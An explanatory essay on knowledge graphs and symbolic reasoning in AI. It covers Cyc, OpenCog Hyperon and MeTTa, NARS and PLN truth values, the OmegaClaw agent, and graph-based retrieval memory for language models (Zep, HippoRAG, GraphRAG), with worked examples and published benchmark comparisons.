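In 2023 Marcus and Lenat co-wrote a paper listing 16 abilities that a general AI needs before people can trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. It should be able to explain any answer down to the sources of the facts it used, withdraw conclusions when new information arrives, keep contexts apart, model what other people know, and recognise the limits of its own knowledge. Everyone it affects should be able to inspect its ethical principles. The list also includes speed and breadth.

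Some items, such as fluency with quantifiers and reasoning within contexts, seem to describe Cyc, so it naturally does well on them. Lenat and Marcus also accept that the demand for explanations is stricter than what people usually ask of each other. It is still a reasonable demand for a machine that recommends surgery. They acknowledge that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that its grasp of English is worse than a chatbot's, and that it is often too slow.

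They therefore propose five ways to combine the two. Cyc could reject a language model's false statements, generate billions of common-sense sentences for training, draw further conclusions from a conversation, or supply an auditable argument for an answer. The language model could in turn translate English into CycL so that Cyc grows faster.

Rejecting false statements sounds the most useful, but common sense can catch only some of them. If a model writes that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Houston, Cyc can derive Austin and flag the error. Lenat and Marcus open with a medical citation that ChatGPT made up, with a real journal and real authors. Common sense can't catch that mistake because nothing about the citation is implausible. Someone would have to look up the article, which a search engine can do without Cyc.

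All of these schemes except mass-producing training sentences also depend heavily on translation. Lenat and Marcus had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, translate into CycL a question about whether somebody had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked right at first glance, but it treated the date, not the person, as the one doing the touching. Newer models translate far better, but when a translation is wrong, Cyc still gives a sound argument about something other than what the writer meant.

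An argument that Cyc builds after the fact can help test a conclusion, but it may not show how another system reached it. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistics suggested links between mutations and diseases, and Cyc looked for a causal chain behind each one to help find out whether the link was real. Some chains implied further effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could check for in the patient records. A similar argument for a language model's answer wouldn't explain why the model gave it, since the model may have reached the answer in some other way.

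Lenat and Marcus report no measured improvement in a language model from any of the five. Other researchers can't easily try them. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up the same list of requirements but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and suggests that being closed may be why it had so little influence on AI research.

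### Hand-writing, logic and graphs

Cyc's failure to become a general intelligence is weak evidence about knowledge graphs, because its builders gave up a graph-like notation within a few years when it couldn't express enough. Lenat and Marcus still call such restricted languages "baby-talk". A defender of graphs can answer that Cyc's expressive language made inference slow. There is a mathematical theory of this trade-off between expressiveness and speed.

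Cyc offers mixed evidence about reasoning with logic. Its general theorem prover sits idle, which is strong evidence against running one general method over a very expressive language and millions of rules. Its specialised reasoners also use logic, and they work, but each covers only certain kinds of problem, and people wrote them one at a time. Much of Cyc's competence therefore comes from hand-written programs as well as hand-written knowledge.

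Writing common sense down by hand has been the least successful approach. Forty years of work on Cyc produced a large and apparently reusable store of rules, but not the take-off the project was meant to achieve. Lenat's supporters could argue that Cyc was never fairly tested, because it never learned to read well enough to use what it had. This defence is weak, because the hand-written knowledge was supposed to make reading possible.

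Some researchers still want a shared store of common sense despite these disappointments. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and 30 co-authors (2025) take Cyc as the model for a goal they think AI still has. Builders today would have language models, which Lenat lacked for most of his career, to turn English into logic, so they might not need to type much by hand. But a program that can translate almost any sentence correctly can already work out whether the horse or the barn was wet. It has much of the common sense that Lenat thought people would have to write down first, so the remaining reason to write it down is that people can check it.

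## The case for a graph that rewrites itself

People at Cycorp wrote Cyc's rules by hand, along with the specialised reasoners that made those rules usable. Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project, wants a machine that can write both itself. In *OpenCog Hyperon* he recalls that, as a young reader of AI research, he thought it absurd to enter all of a mind's knowledge by hand. His alternative is one large graph that holds the machine's facts, rules and programs, so that the programs can inspect and change each other.

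A machine that stores its methods of reasoning in the same form as its facts could, in principle, find and replace its own slow methods, a job that Cycorp's staff had to do for Cyc. So far there is little evidence that any machine can do this well.

### One store for every process

The graph is a metagraph called the Atomspace. Goertzel's team calls both its nodes and its links "atoms", and these can carry labels, such as a type or a truth value.

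The design took several attempts. In Webmind, which Goertzel's company built in the late 1990s, the system looped through many small agents that each did part of the thinking. In its successor, Novamente, a few processes for reasoning, learning and attention took turns working on a central store, the first Atomspace. Goertzel thinks the earlier arrangement would suit a computer with many thousands of independent processors, while the later one suits ordinary computers, which separate memory from processing. Large parts of Novamente became the open-source OpenCog in 2008. OpenCog was hard to use and scale, and when two developers connected it to a neural-network library, the combination ran slowly. Around 2020 the team started to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon.

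Hyperon's developers considered using an existing graph database but decided against it. Alexey Potapov, one of the main developers, explains that an ordinary graph is a collection of triples, whereas a metagraph is a collection of trees, because a link can contain links that contain further links. Storing those trees in a graph database takes extra nodes that every search must treat specially, which is inconvenient but workable.

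Potapov's second reason is stronger. In an ordinary graph database, variables appear only in the query. Hyperon also stores expressions that contain variables, to represent general rules, so a search has to find values for variables in both the query and the stored expressions, a process called unification. Potapov says that none of the available query engines supported unification, and that it was easier to build on a simple store that looks up values by key.

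Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s, already depends on unification. The developers object that Prolog commits them to one style of reasoning and has no knowledge base of its own. Yet OmegaClaw, an agent that Goertzel's colleagues built on Hyperon, uses a version of the system that needs Prolog to run, according to the installation steps in *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the software company Fetch.ai. So the developers have a good case against graph databases but a weaker one for building everything from scratch.

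### The Dallas question in MeTTa

MeTTa is Hyperon's programming language. A MeTTa program is a set of expressions, which are lists in brackets, and the expressions sit in the Atomspace along with everything else. A name that starts with a dollar sign is a variable. Here are the three facts about Texas, followed by the question:

```
(located_in Dallas Texas)
(is_a Texas US_state)
(capital Texas Austin)

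! (match &self
     (, (located_in Dallas $s)
        (is_a $s US_state)
        (capital $s $c))
     $c)
```

The exclamation mark tells the program to run the expression now instead of storing it. `&self` is the Atomspace that contains the program. The comma means that all three patterns must match with the same values for their variables, and the final `$c` is what to return. The matching then goes like this:

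1. The program looks for stored expressions that it can make identical to `(located_in Dallas $s)` by choosing a value for `$s`. Only the first fact fits, so `$s` becomes Texas.
2. The second pattern is now `(is_a Texas US_state)`. It has no variables left, and the program finds it in the Atomspace.
3. The third pattern is now `(capital Texas $c)`. It matches the third fact, so `$c` becomes Austin.
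4. The program returns Austin.

Any graph database could do the same. The advantage of MeTTa appears when Ann's mistaken belief goes in, because it fits in a single expression:

```
(believes Ann (capital Texas Houston))
```

The Dallas query ignores this expression, because the search compares whole expressions and this one starts with "believes". But a program can still look inside it. To find people who are wrong about a capital, it can use these two patterns together:

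```
(, (believes $who (capital $s $guess))
   (capital $s $c))
```

They match with Ann, Texas, Houston and Austin, and a test that `$guess` differs from `$c` leaves only the people who are mistaken.

General rules are expressions too. The rule that a capital is located in the place it governs looks like this, with a query that uses it:

```
(Implies (capital $x $y) (located_in $y $x))

! (match &self (Implies (capital Texas Austin) $new) $new)
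```

Here the stored rule and the query both have variables. The program makes them identical by setting `$x` to Texas, `$y` to Austin and `$new` to `(located_in Austin Texas)`, which it returns as a new fact. Potapov could not get this two-sided matching from a graph database.

### Programs as parts of the graph

A MeTTa function is an expression that starts with an equals sign. This one answers the Dallas question for any city:

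```
(= (state_capital_for $city)
   (match &self
      (, (located_in $city $s)
         (is_a $s US_state)
         (capital $s $c))
      $c))
```

When somebody runs `(state_capital_for Dallas)`, the interpreter searches the Atomspace for an expression of the form `(= (state_capital_for Dallas) $r)`. It finds the definition, sets `$city` to Dallas, and runs the query in the second half of the definition. Calling a function is therefore also a search of the graph. Another program can search for the same definition and replace it with a better one.

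Suppose a program notices that people often ask about Dallas, and adds a shortcut:

```
(= (state_capital_for Dallas) Austin)
```

MeTTa returns every result it can find, so the function would now return Austin twice, once from the original definition and once from the shortcut. If Texas later moved its capital to Houston and somebody updated the fact, the function would return both Houston and Austin. Soar's compiled rules can go out of date in the same way. An ordinary MeTTa query for `(= $call Austin)` would find the shortcut, but some process has to initiate it. A program that writes its own shortcuts therefore needs to record which facts each one depends on.

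This ability to treat programs as data is the main reason for having a new language. If the developers wrote their rules of inference in Python, Potapov argues, Hyperon couldn't reason about them. Goertzel had been wary of creating a new language. After some attempts in the 1990s, he decided that AI researchers should resist inventing languages, because many who did so found 30 years later that they had spent most of their careers on the language. He defends this one on the grounds that the team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

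Hyperon can't rewrite everything, however. Arithmetic, neural networks and the `match` function itself are ordinary code, which MeTTa reaches through wrappers called grounded atoms. A program can swap one grounded atom for another, but it can't query how one works. Adam Vandervorst, another of the developers, gives the example of a programmer whose code used the comma as a symbol for a pair. The code broke when the team changed `match` so that a comma meant "match all of these patterns". If `match` had been written in MeTTa, a program could have searched its definition and warned him. This seriously limits the idea of a self-rewriting graph, because the more a machine relies on a wrapped neural network, the less of its thinking it can inspect or rewrite.

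### How NARS counts evidence

One well-developed scheme for truth values comes from NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which Pei Wang has worked on since the 1990s. Wang also helped to build Novamente. He assumes that a mind never has enough knowledge or enough time, so any statement may need revising. Each statement in NARS therefore has two numbers:

frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

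Here w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence, w is the amount of all evidence, and k is a constant, usually 1.

Ann may think Houston is the capital of Texas because it is the largest city there. How good is the rule that a state's largest city is its capital? Suppose a program checks four states. Phoenix, Denver and Atlanta fit the rule, and Houston doesn't:

f = 3/4 = 0.75, c = 4/5 = 0.80

A second source covers eight more states. Boston fits, while Los Angeles, New York, Chicago, Jacksonville, Philadelphia, Seattle and Detroit don't:

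f = 1/8 = 0.125, c = 8/9 = 0.889

To combine the two, NARS adds up the evidence. This is revision:

f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 8) = 0.333, c = 12/13 = 0.923

Confidence went up even though the sources disagreed, because it measures only the amount of evidence, not whether the evidence agrees. The true share is 17 of 50 states, or 0.34, so the estimate from 12 states is very close, partly by luck. NARS tracks where evidence came from and doesn't use revision to combine sources that overlap, since that would count some cities twice.

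Confidence, c, determines the width of the range in which the frequency could fall after the next k observations. With k = 1, checking one more state would change the frequency to either 4/13 (0.308) or 5/13 (0.385). The gap between them is 1/13, which equals 1 − c.

For deduction, NARS uses this rule:

f = f₁ f₂, c = f₁ f₂ c₁ c₂

Take the premises "a state's largest city is a state capital" (0.333, 0.923) and "Houston is a state's largest city" (1, 0.9). Then:

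f = 0.333 × 1 = 0.333

c = 0.333 × 1 × 0.923 × 0.9 = 0.277

NARS concludes, very tentatively, that Houston might be a state capital. Its confidence of 0.277 is equivalent to 0.277 / (1 − 0.277) = 0.38 of an observation. If an atlas then shows that Houston is not a capital, with frequency 0 and confidence 0.9, that evidence is equivalent to nine observations, and revision lowers the frequency to 0.01. So a guess from a weak rule does little harm once better evidence arrives, and nobody has to find and delete it.

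The same rule makes the weakness of Cyc's long arguments explicit. After 100 premises, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.99, the conclusion still has frequency 1, but its confidence falls to 0.37, a signal that a program should not rely on it.

The numbers are less objective than they look, though. Somebody chose the value of k, and with k = 10, the 12 cities would give a confidence of 0.55 instead of 0.92. Somebody also chose the 0.9 for the atlas. Counting evidence is easy with a list of cities, but much harder with a thousand web pages that copy from each other.

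### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Goertzel, Matthew Iklé and colleagues developed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) for Novamente and later OpenCog. PLN gives each statement a strength and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The strength is a probability, so it should obey the rules of probability theory, at least approximately.

Suppose 80% of the cities in a travel guide are the largest in their state, and a third of largest cities are capitals. What share of the guide's cities are capitals? NARS multiplies 0.8 by 0.333 to get 0.267. But this ignores the other 20% of the guide's cities, some of which may be capitals too. PLN adds them in:

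s_AC = s_AB s_BC + (1 − s_AB) (s_C − s_B s_BC) / (1 − s_B)

A stands for the guide's cities, B for largest cities and C for capitals. s_AB is the share of A that is also in B, while s_B and s_C are the shares of all the cities in the graph that belong to B and C. If the graph has 100 cities, of which 50 are the largest in their state and 50 are capitals, then:

- guide cities that are the largest in their state: 0.8 × 0.333 = 0.267
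- other guide cities: 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.333) / 0.5 = 0.133
- total: 0.40

PLN's answer is better if its assumptions hold. It needs figures for how common largest cities and capitals are in general, and it assumes that the guide didn't favour capitals within either group, though a travel guide probably does. Wang would reply that a machine with limited knowledge often lacks these background figures, and that NARS can do without them. NARS also gives its answer of 0.267 a confidence of only 0.22, if the guide's figure has a confidence of 0.9, which marks the answer as very tentative. PLN seems preferable where the machine has good statistics, and NARS where it has little data.

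### What to think about next

Both NARS and OpenCog limit what they consider at any moment. In NARS, every concept, task and belief has a priority. On each cycle the program picks a concept, then a task and a belief within it, each with a probability roughly proportional to its priority. It then applies whichever rules fit and stores the results. If there are only three concepts, Dallas with priority 0.9, Texas with 0.6 and Ann with 0.3, it picks Dallas about half the time, Texas a third and Ann a sixth. Priorities fade unless something renews them, and because each container has a fixed size, new items push out those with the lowest priority.

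This means NARS can always give its best answer so far and improve it later. But when it is busy, it may answer the Dallas question late, or forget the link from Texas to Austin before using it. Wang accepts this as a consequence of working with limited resources, and people forget things too.

OpenCog treats attention as a currency. Each atom has a short-term importance, which determines whether processes work on it now, and a long-term importance, which determines whether it stays in memory. Atoms earn wages when a process finds them useful, pay rent while they are in focus, and pass some importance to the atoms they link to. The total supply is limited, so when one atom gains importance, others lose it. Suppose the Texas atom has 20 units, pays one unit of rent per cycle, and needs at least 10 to stay in focus. If it earns nothing, it drops out on the eleventh cycle.

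Spreading importance in this way resembles activation in ACT-R, but it rewards usefulness, while ACT-R was fitted to human response times. It also shares ACT-R's problem with well-connected concepts. If Texas spreads 10 units of importance evenly over 1,000 links, each neighbour gets only 0.01, and Austin gets no more than any other fact about Texas. Spreading importance helps only if some links get much more than others. Learning which links should get more for a given question is hard, and it may be most of what makes a reasoner intelligent.

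### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel claims that the shared graph lets different kinds of learning help each other, which he calls cognitive synergy. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2018), he argues that each kind of learning eventually runs into a combinatorial explosion, where the possibilities multiply with every step until no computer can try them all. He concludes that a general intelligence needs several methods, suited to different kinds of memory such as facts, skills and experiences, and that when one method gets stuck, another must be able to help.

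For example, a program might need to prove something in six steps, with 100 rules available at each step. That gives 100⁶ possible chains, or a trillion. A second program, which looks for patterns in past proofs, finds that only 10 of the rules have ever been useful for this kind of problem. Restricting the first program to those 10 leaves 10⁶ chains, or a million, which a computer can check quickly. But if the proof needs one of the other 90 rules, the first program will never find it.

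Goertzel's formal definition compares costs. In outline, two methods have synergy when:

cost of the direct route > cost of translating the problem + cost of the second method + cost of translating the result back

Goertzel wants a single graph because, if each method had its own format, translating between them could take more work than it saved. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) calls a common representation critical for synergy between methods in practice.

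The definition shows where the claim might fail. Translation is easy between two programs that both work on atoms, but hard between atoms and a neural network's weights. OpenCog's connection to a neural-network library, for example, was slow. Programs can also share a format but interpret it differently. NARS and PLN can read the same two premises about the travel guide from the same graph, and one will write back 0.27 and the other 0.40. A third program that averages these values would get a number with no clear meaning.

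Synergy should also be measurable. Researchers could run the same system on the same problems with its methods working together and then separately, and compare the results. Goertzel fairly describes his 2018 paper as a step toward evaluating how much synergy a design allows. The paper makes the claim precise enough to test, but a sceptic would need to see test results to be persuaded.

Artem Sukhobokov and colleagues reach a similar view about shared representation in *A Universal Knowledge Model and Cognitive Architecture for Prototyping AGI* (2024). They surveyed 42 cognitive architectures and found that none had all the parts they thought a general intelligence needed, which include emotional control, ethics and reflection. They propose a new architecture whose knowledge base combines texts, images, logical rules, databases and neural networks using archigraphs, an extension of metagraphs.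 The plan is ambitious, but it mostly solves the easier half of the problem, which is storing different kinds of knowledge together. Even if a knowledge base holds both a neural network and a sentence, there may be no program that can use one to interpret the other.

### Results so far

Goertzel acknowledged in 2021 that the earlier systems, Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog, had each supported some narrow applications, and that their experiments on general intelligence were meant more to build understanding than to get impressive results. That aim was reasonable in 2001, but after more than two decades it leaves supporters with very little evidence to cite.

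In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon (2023) tested a version of NARS against Q-learning, a standard method that learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. They found NARS competitive on small simulated tasks, particularly where the same action could have different outcomes. This is independent evidence that NARS can learn to act under uncertainty. But Q-learning dates from 1989, and the tasks were far simpler than those people now give to language models.

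Hyperon is still at an early stage. Robotics and Automation News reported that the first test version, Alpha 1, appeared at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon. According to MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), Goertzel released a whitepaper in late 2025 that combines Hyperon with PRIMUS, a design for how a mind sets goals and discovers patterns.

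The most concrete product is OmegaClaw, which Patrick Hammer wrote after Goertzel challenged him to rebuild a popular type of AI agent in MeTTa. It joins a language model to the Atomspace. The main loop is only about 200 lines of MeTTa and works roughly as follows:

1. A message arrives from a user. The program builds a prompt from the recent history, items from long-term memory and a list of skills, each described in a sentence.
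2. The language model chooses a skill, such as searching the web, saving a memory, or running NARS's logic or PLN.
3. The program runs the skill and puts the result in the next prompt.
4. The loop repeats, by default for up to 50 turns after each message. The agent then idles, but wakes every ten minutes for one more turn.

Skills and settings are MeTTa expressions. To add a web search, for example, a developer writes an equality that connects the name `tavily-search` to Python code, and adds a sentence to tell the language model that the skill exists. The agent can also write and change code, including its own.

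In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes weeks of conversation with Max, the first OmegaClaw agent. He reports that Max found a real gap in a mathematical argument about honesty and proposed a way to close it. He also finds that such agents have "more sense of a there there" than ordinary chatbots. This is one developer's impression of his own system, and the language model could be responsible for nearly all of the behavior he describes. Neither his account nor Fetch.ai's guide gives a score on a widely used benchmark. Running the same language model on the same tasks with and without the Atomspace would be a simple and very useful test of how much the graph contributes.

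The self-rewriting is also less complete than the words "Reprogrammed Itself" in the post's subtitle suggest. A few days later, Goertzel asked Max whether it could audit its own beliefs for contradictions. Max replied that it had written much of the code but that none of it was running in its main loop yet. Writing code and waiting for permission to turn it on is sensible, but ordinary coding agents can do that without a knowledge graph.

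Goertzel describes Max as an ordinary language model with a thin layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning on top, and doesn't claim that it is a human-level intelligence. He says it still lacks several abilities, including sophisticated control of inference and a way to create new concepts. The shared graph was supposed to provide these abilities. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written after a 2026 conference, he describes plans for groups of such agents to write and test improvements to AI systems, and says preliminary versions are already in use.

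OmegaClaw also changes the graph's role. The Atomspace was originally meant to be the mind's whole memory, but in an OmegaClaw agent it is closer to a reference store beside a language model, which determines when to query it. The model could still name Austin as the capital of Texas if somebody deleted that link from the graph.

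## The case for a graph as a language model's memory

Many engineers want an arrangement like OmegaClaw's, in which a language model does the reasoning and a graph stores facts for it. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so on its own it has no record of what a user said last week or what is in a company's files. Retraining it for every new fact would be expensive and could make it lose older ones. It is much easier to keep the facts outside the model and copy the relevant ones into the prompt, the text the model takes as input before it answers.

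That is a good argument for an external memory, but the memory could be a folder of documents with a search program instead of a graph. Supporters of graphs therefore need to show that storing the links between facts is worth the extra work.

### What plain retrieval misses

The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, works without a graph. A program cuts the documents into short passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a vector. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector too, finds the ten or so passages with the most similar vectors, and puts them in the prompt.

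Suppose the documents contain "Dallas is a large city in Texas" and one sentence about each of the 50 state capitals. The question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" clearly resembles the Dallas sentence, but it resembles "Austin is the capital of Texas" only slightly more than "Sacramento is the capital of California". If the 50 capital sentences tied for the nine remaining places in the prompt, the one about Austin would have an 18% chance of being included.

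Real vectors do better than this because the network has learned from public text that Dallas and Texas go together, but it hasn't learned such links for the names in a company's private files. In a graph, the sentences about Dallas and Austin share the node for Texas, so a program that starts at Dallas reaches Austin in two steps, even if the sentences are worded very differently.

### From a message to a prompt

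Zep, a commercial memory service for AI agents, turns conversations into a graph (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025). Suppose that on 10 March Ann writes, "I moved to Austin on 1 March."

1. A language model reads the message together with the four before it, and lists the people and things it mentions, here Ann and Austin.
2. The program searches for stored nodes with similar names or vectors. The model judges whether this Ann is the Ann already in the graph, and if so the program merges the two.
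3. The model writes the facts as links, such as (Ann, lives in, Austin). The program connects each link to the message it came from, so that people can check the source.
4. The model works out when the fact became true. If Ann had written "nine days ago", it would count back from the date of the message.
5. The model compares the new link with similar older ones. Since (Ann, lives in, Dallas) contradicts it, the program gives the older link an end date.

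Each link can have four dates, two for the world and two for the system's own records:

| Link | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked as outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann lives in Dallas | 1 June 2024 | 1 March 2026 | 5 January 2026 | 10 March 2026 |
| Ann lives in Austin | 1 March 2026 | | 10 March 2026 | |

*Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of such designs, uses the terms valid time and transaction time for this distinction. For example, an assistant might send Ann's parcel to Dallas on 5 March, when she already lives in Austin, because her new address doesn't reach the system until 10 March. With only one pair of dates, nobody could tell whether the address was updated late or the assistant made a mistake.

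Given a question, Zep searches for matching words, similar vectors and nodes a few links away. It ranks the results and puts the top-ranked facts in the prompt, with the dates between which each was true. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time during the search. The language model therefore has to use the dates to work out which facts apply, and the search may leave out a relevant fact from the right month.

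A bigger worry is that Zep always gives priority to the newer of two conflicting facts. That works for addresses, but if Ann tells the assistant that the capital of Texas is Houston, the program may mark the correct link to Austin as outdated. According to Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?*, the program keeps outdated facts instead of deleting them, so the mistake can be reversed if someone notices it.

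Other agent memories use looser graphs. A-MEM stores each memory as a note with keywords and tags, links it to related notes, and revises old notes as new ones arrive. MAGMA keeps separate but connected graphs for entities, events, time and meaning.

### HippoRAG and personalised PageRank

HippoRAG uses the graph to find passages, which the language model then reads. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of looking for a Stanford professor who researches Alzheimer's disease. One passage may mention that Professor Thomas works at Stanford and another that he studies Alzheimer's. Neither passage matches the whole question well, but both lead to the node for Thomas.

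The model first extracts triples from every passage. Instead of merging similar names, the program adds a link between any two whose vectors have a similarity above 0.8. When a question arrives, the model picks out the names in it, and the program matches them to nodes. It then runs personalised PageRank, which *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains as a random walk that keeps returning to its starting point. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. The scores change at each step like this:

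pₜ₊₁ = α s + (1 − α) M pₜ

Here pₜ is the list of scores after t steps, and s is the list of starting scores, split among the nodes named in the question. M is a table of the probabilities of moving from each node to each of its neighbours. The probability of jumping back to the start is α, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5.

The Dallas question contains one node, Dallas. In this example, the walker can cross links in either direction and is equally likely to choose any of them. Dallas has one neighbour, Texas, which has three neighbours: Dallas, Austin and US state.

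- **Step 1.** Half the score returns to Dallas and the other half moves on to Texas.
- **Step 2.** The 0.5 at Dallas moves to Texas, and the 0.5 at Texas splits into three parts of 0.167. The formula halves all of these and then adds 0.5 to Dallas.

| | Dallas | Texas | Austin | US state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
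| After many steps | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The program scores each passage by adding up the scores of its nodes. "Austin is the capital of Texas" gets 0.333 + 0.056 = 0.389, and "Sacramento is the capital of California" gets 0. The Austin sentence, which plain retrieval could easily miss, is now near the top.

However, the walk doesn't use the labels on the links. If the graph also has a link from Houston to Texas, "Houston is in Texas" scores the same as the sentence about Austin. In a large collection, thousands of passages might mention Texas, and the walk alone can't pick out the one about its capital.

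HippoRAG 2, presented in *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), partly fixes this. It compares the whole question with whole triples, so the word "capital" now affects the match, and a language model discards triples that look irrelevant. Passages also become nodes, with starting scores based on how closely they resemble the question. This combines plain retrieval with the graph search. The result still depends on the extracted triples, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that many errors in such systems now come from extraction, not from the search.

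### GraphRAG's summaries of clusters

A question such as "What are the main themes in these podcasts?" is about the whole collection, so no single passage answers it, and ten passages retrieved for their similarity to the question are a poor sample of the collection. Edge, Trinh and colleagues at Microsoft designed GraphRAG for such questions (*From Local to Global*, 2024).

After the model has extracted a graph, an algorithm divides it into clusters of closely linked nodes, and divides those into smaller clusters. The model writes a summary of every cluster. To answer a question, it reads the summaries in batches, writes a partial answer from each batch, and rates how helpful that answer is from 0 to 100. The program drops the answers rated 0, and the model combines the most helpful ones. A summary of the cluster around Texas would probably mention oil, ranching and the largest cities, but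 it might well leave out a small town that somebody asks about.

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts, where a token is a word or part of a word. They asked 125 broad questions that a language model had written. They also tried a method with no graph, in which the model read all the transcripts in batches and combined its partial answers as GraphRAG does.

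| | Factual claims per answer | Tokens read per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 26.5 | up to 8,000 |
| GraphRAG, top-level summaries | 32.2 | 26,657 |
| All the text, no graph | 31.4 | 1,014,611 |

GraphRAG clearly beat plain retrieval, but its lead over the method without a graph was not statistically significant. The fuller answers therefore seem to come from covering the whole collection. The graph reduces the reading this requires, because the top-level summaries take 97% fewer tokens to read than the full text. Building the graph took 281 minutes and required reading all the text at least once, so it is only worthwhile for people who ask many broad questions about the same documents.

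A language model also compared pairs of answers in this test and preferred GraphRAG's. Such judgments can be unreliable, since Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG vs. GraphRAG* that a model's preference sometimes reversed when they swapped the order of the two answers. GPT-5.4, a newer judge, still did this, but less often. On questions about particular people or events, their judge rated plain retrieval more comprehensive and GraphRAG's broad summaries more varied.

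### Simple look-ups

Han and colleagues provide the best independent comparison. They gave every method the same passages of about 256 tokens and the same vectors, and used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to write all the answers. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. They tested GraphRAG with both "local" search, which starts from nodes that match the question, and "global" search, which uses the high-level summaries.

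The table gives scores out of 100. The scores for Natural Questions (simple look-ups) and HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The score for MultiHop-RAG, which asks about facts spread over several news articles, is the percentage of correct answers.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
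| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |
| GraphRAG, local | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| GraphRAG, global | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| Triples without text | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |

On simple look-ups, no graph method beat plain retrieval. One passage usually contains the whole answer, so the linked material only takes up space. Showing the model only triples was by far the worst method. About a third of the time, the correct answer was not a node in the extracted graph, so the model could not find it there. A graph seems to work much better as an index to the text than as a substitute for it.

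Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. For simple questions about old novels, plain retrieval scored 60.9% and HippoRAG 2 scored 60.1%. On medical guidelines, HippoRAG 2 was slightly ahead, 66.3% to 64.7%. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored much lower on both, with 49.3% on the novels and 38.6% on the guidelines.

Question sets drawn from public knowledge also understate the value of any external memory. In the HippoRAG 2 tests, Llama 3.3 scored 54.9 on Natural Questions with no retrieved text, and plain retrieval with a strong vector model raised this only to 62.0. The model's weights already held many of the answers, but they would not hold a fact like Ann's new address.

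### Multi-hop questions

Graphs do help when an answer needs several facts, though the gain is usually modest. In the table above, HippoRAG 2 beats plain retrieval by about 3 points overall on both multi-hop sets. The gain is much larger on MultiHop-RAG's questions about time, where plain retrieval got 30.7% right and HippoRAG 2 got 49.9%.

The graph methods had a serious weakness on the same test, which includes some questions that the articles don't answer. The right response to these is to admit that, which plain retrieval did 96.0% of the time, HippoRAG 2 85.7%, and GraphRAG's global search only 19.3%. A prompt full of related facts seems to make the model more likely to answer anyway. For a machine's memory, this could easily outweigh 3 points of accuracy, because a user who gets a confident wrong answer about their own past has little reason to check it.

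Xiang and colleagues found a bigger gain. On questions about novels that required connecting several facts, HippoRAG 2 scored 53.4% and plain retrieval 42.9%. On the medical guidelines, the scores were 62.0% and 58.6%. HippoRAG 2's prompts were only slightly longer, at about 1,000 tokens compared with about 900. But Xiang and colleagues wrote their harder questions from chains of linked facts they had extracted from the texts, which probably favours methods that extract and follow the same kind of chain. Even so, the original HippoRAG did worse than plain retrieval on both sets of texts.

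Plain retrieval can also handle multi-hop questions simply by searching more than once. For example, the model looks up Dallas, reads that it is in Texas, and then searches for the capital of Texas. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared the original HippoRAG with IRCoT, which works this way. The table shows how many of the passages needed for an answer were among the first five retrieved.

| | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
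|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, one search | 49.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| HippoRAG, one search | 51.9% | 89.1% | 77.7% |
| Plain retrieval, repeated searches | 53.7% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| HippoRAG, repeated searches | 57.6% | 93.9% | 83.0% |

Repeated plain searches beat a single HippoRAG search on two of the three sets. HippoRAG's designers acknowledge that its large lead on the third, 2WikiMultiHopQA, is partly due to that set's focus on named people and things. They also report that, when a question is asked, a single HippoRAG search is 10 to 30 times cheaper and 6 to 13 times faster than repeated plain searches, and that combining the two methods gave the best results. These are the designers' own figures, but Han and colleagues also found that graph methods usually keep their lead on multi-hop questions when every method can search repeatedly.

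The savings come after a long initial build. For MultiHop-RAG, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare plain retrieval and 5,560 seconds to build GraphRAG's graph. Retrieval for the whole test then took 1,249 seconds with the graph and 1,724 seconds without it. At that rate, GraphRAG would have to run the full test more than 11 times to make up for the longer preparation.

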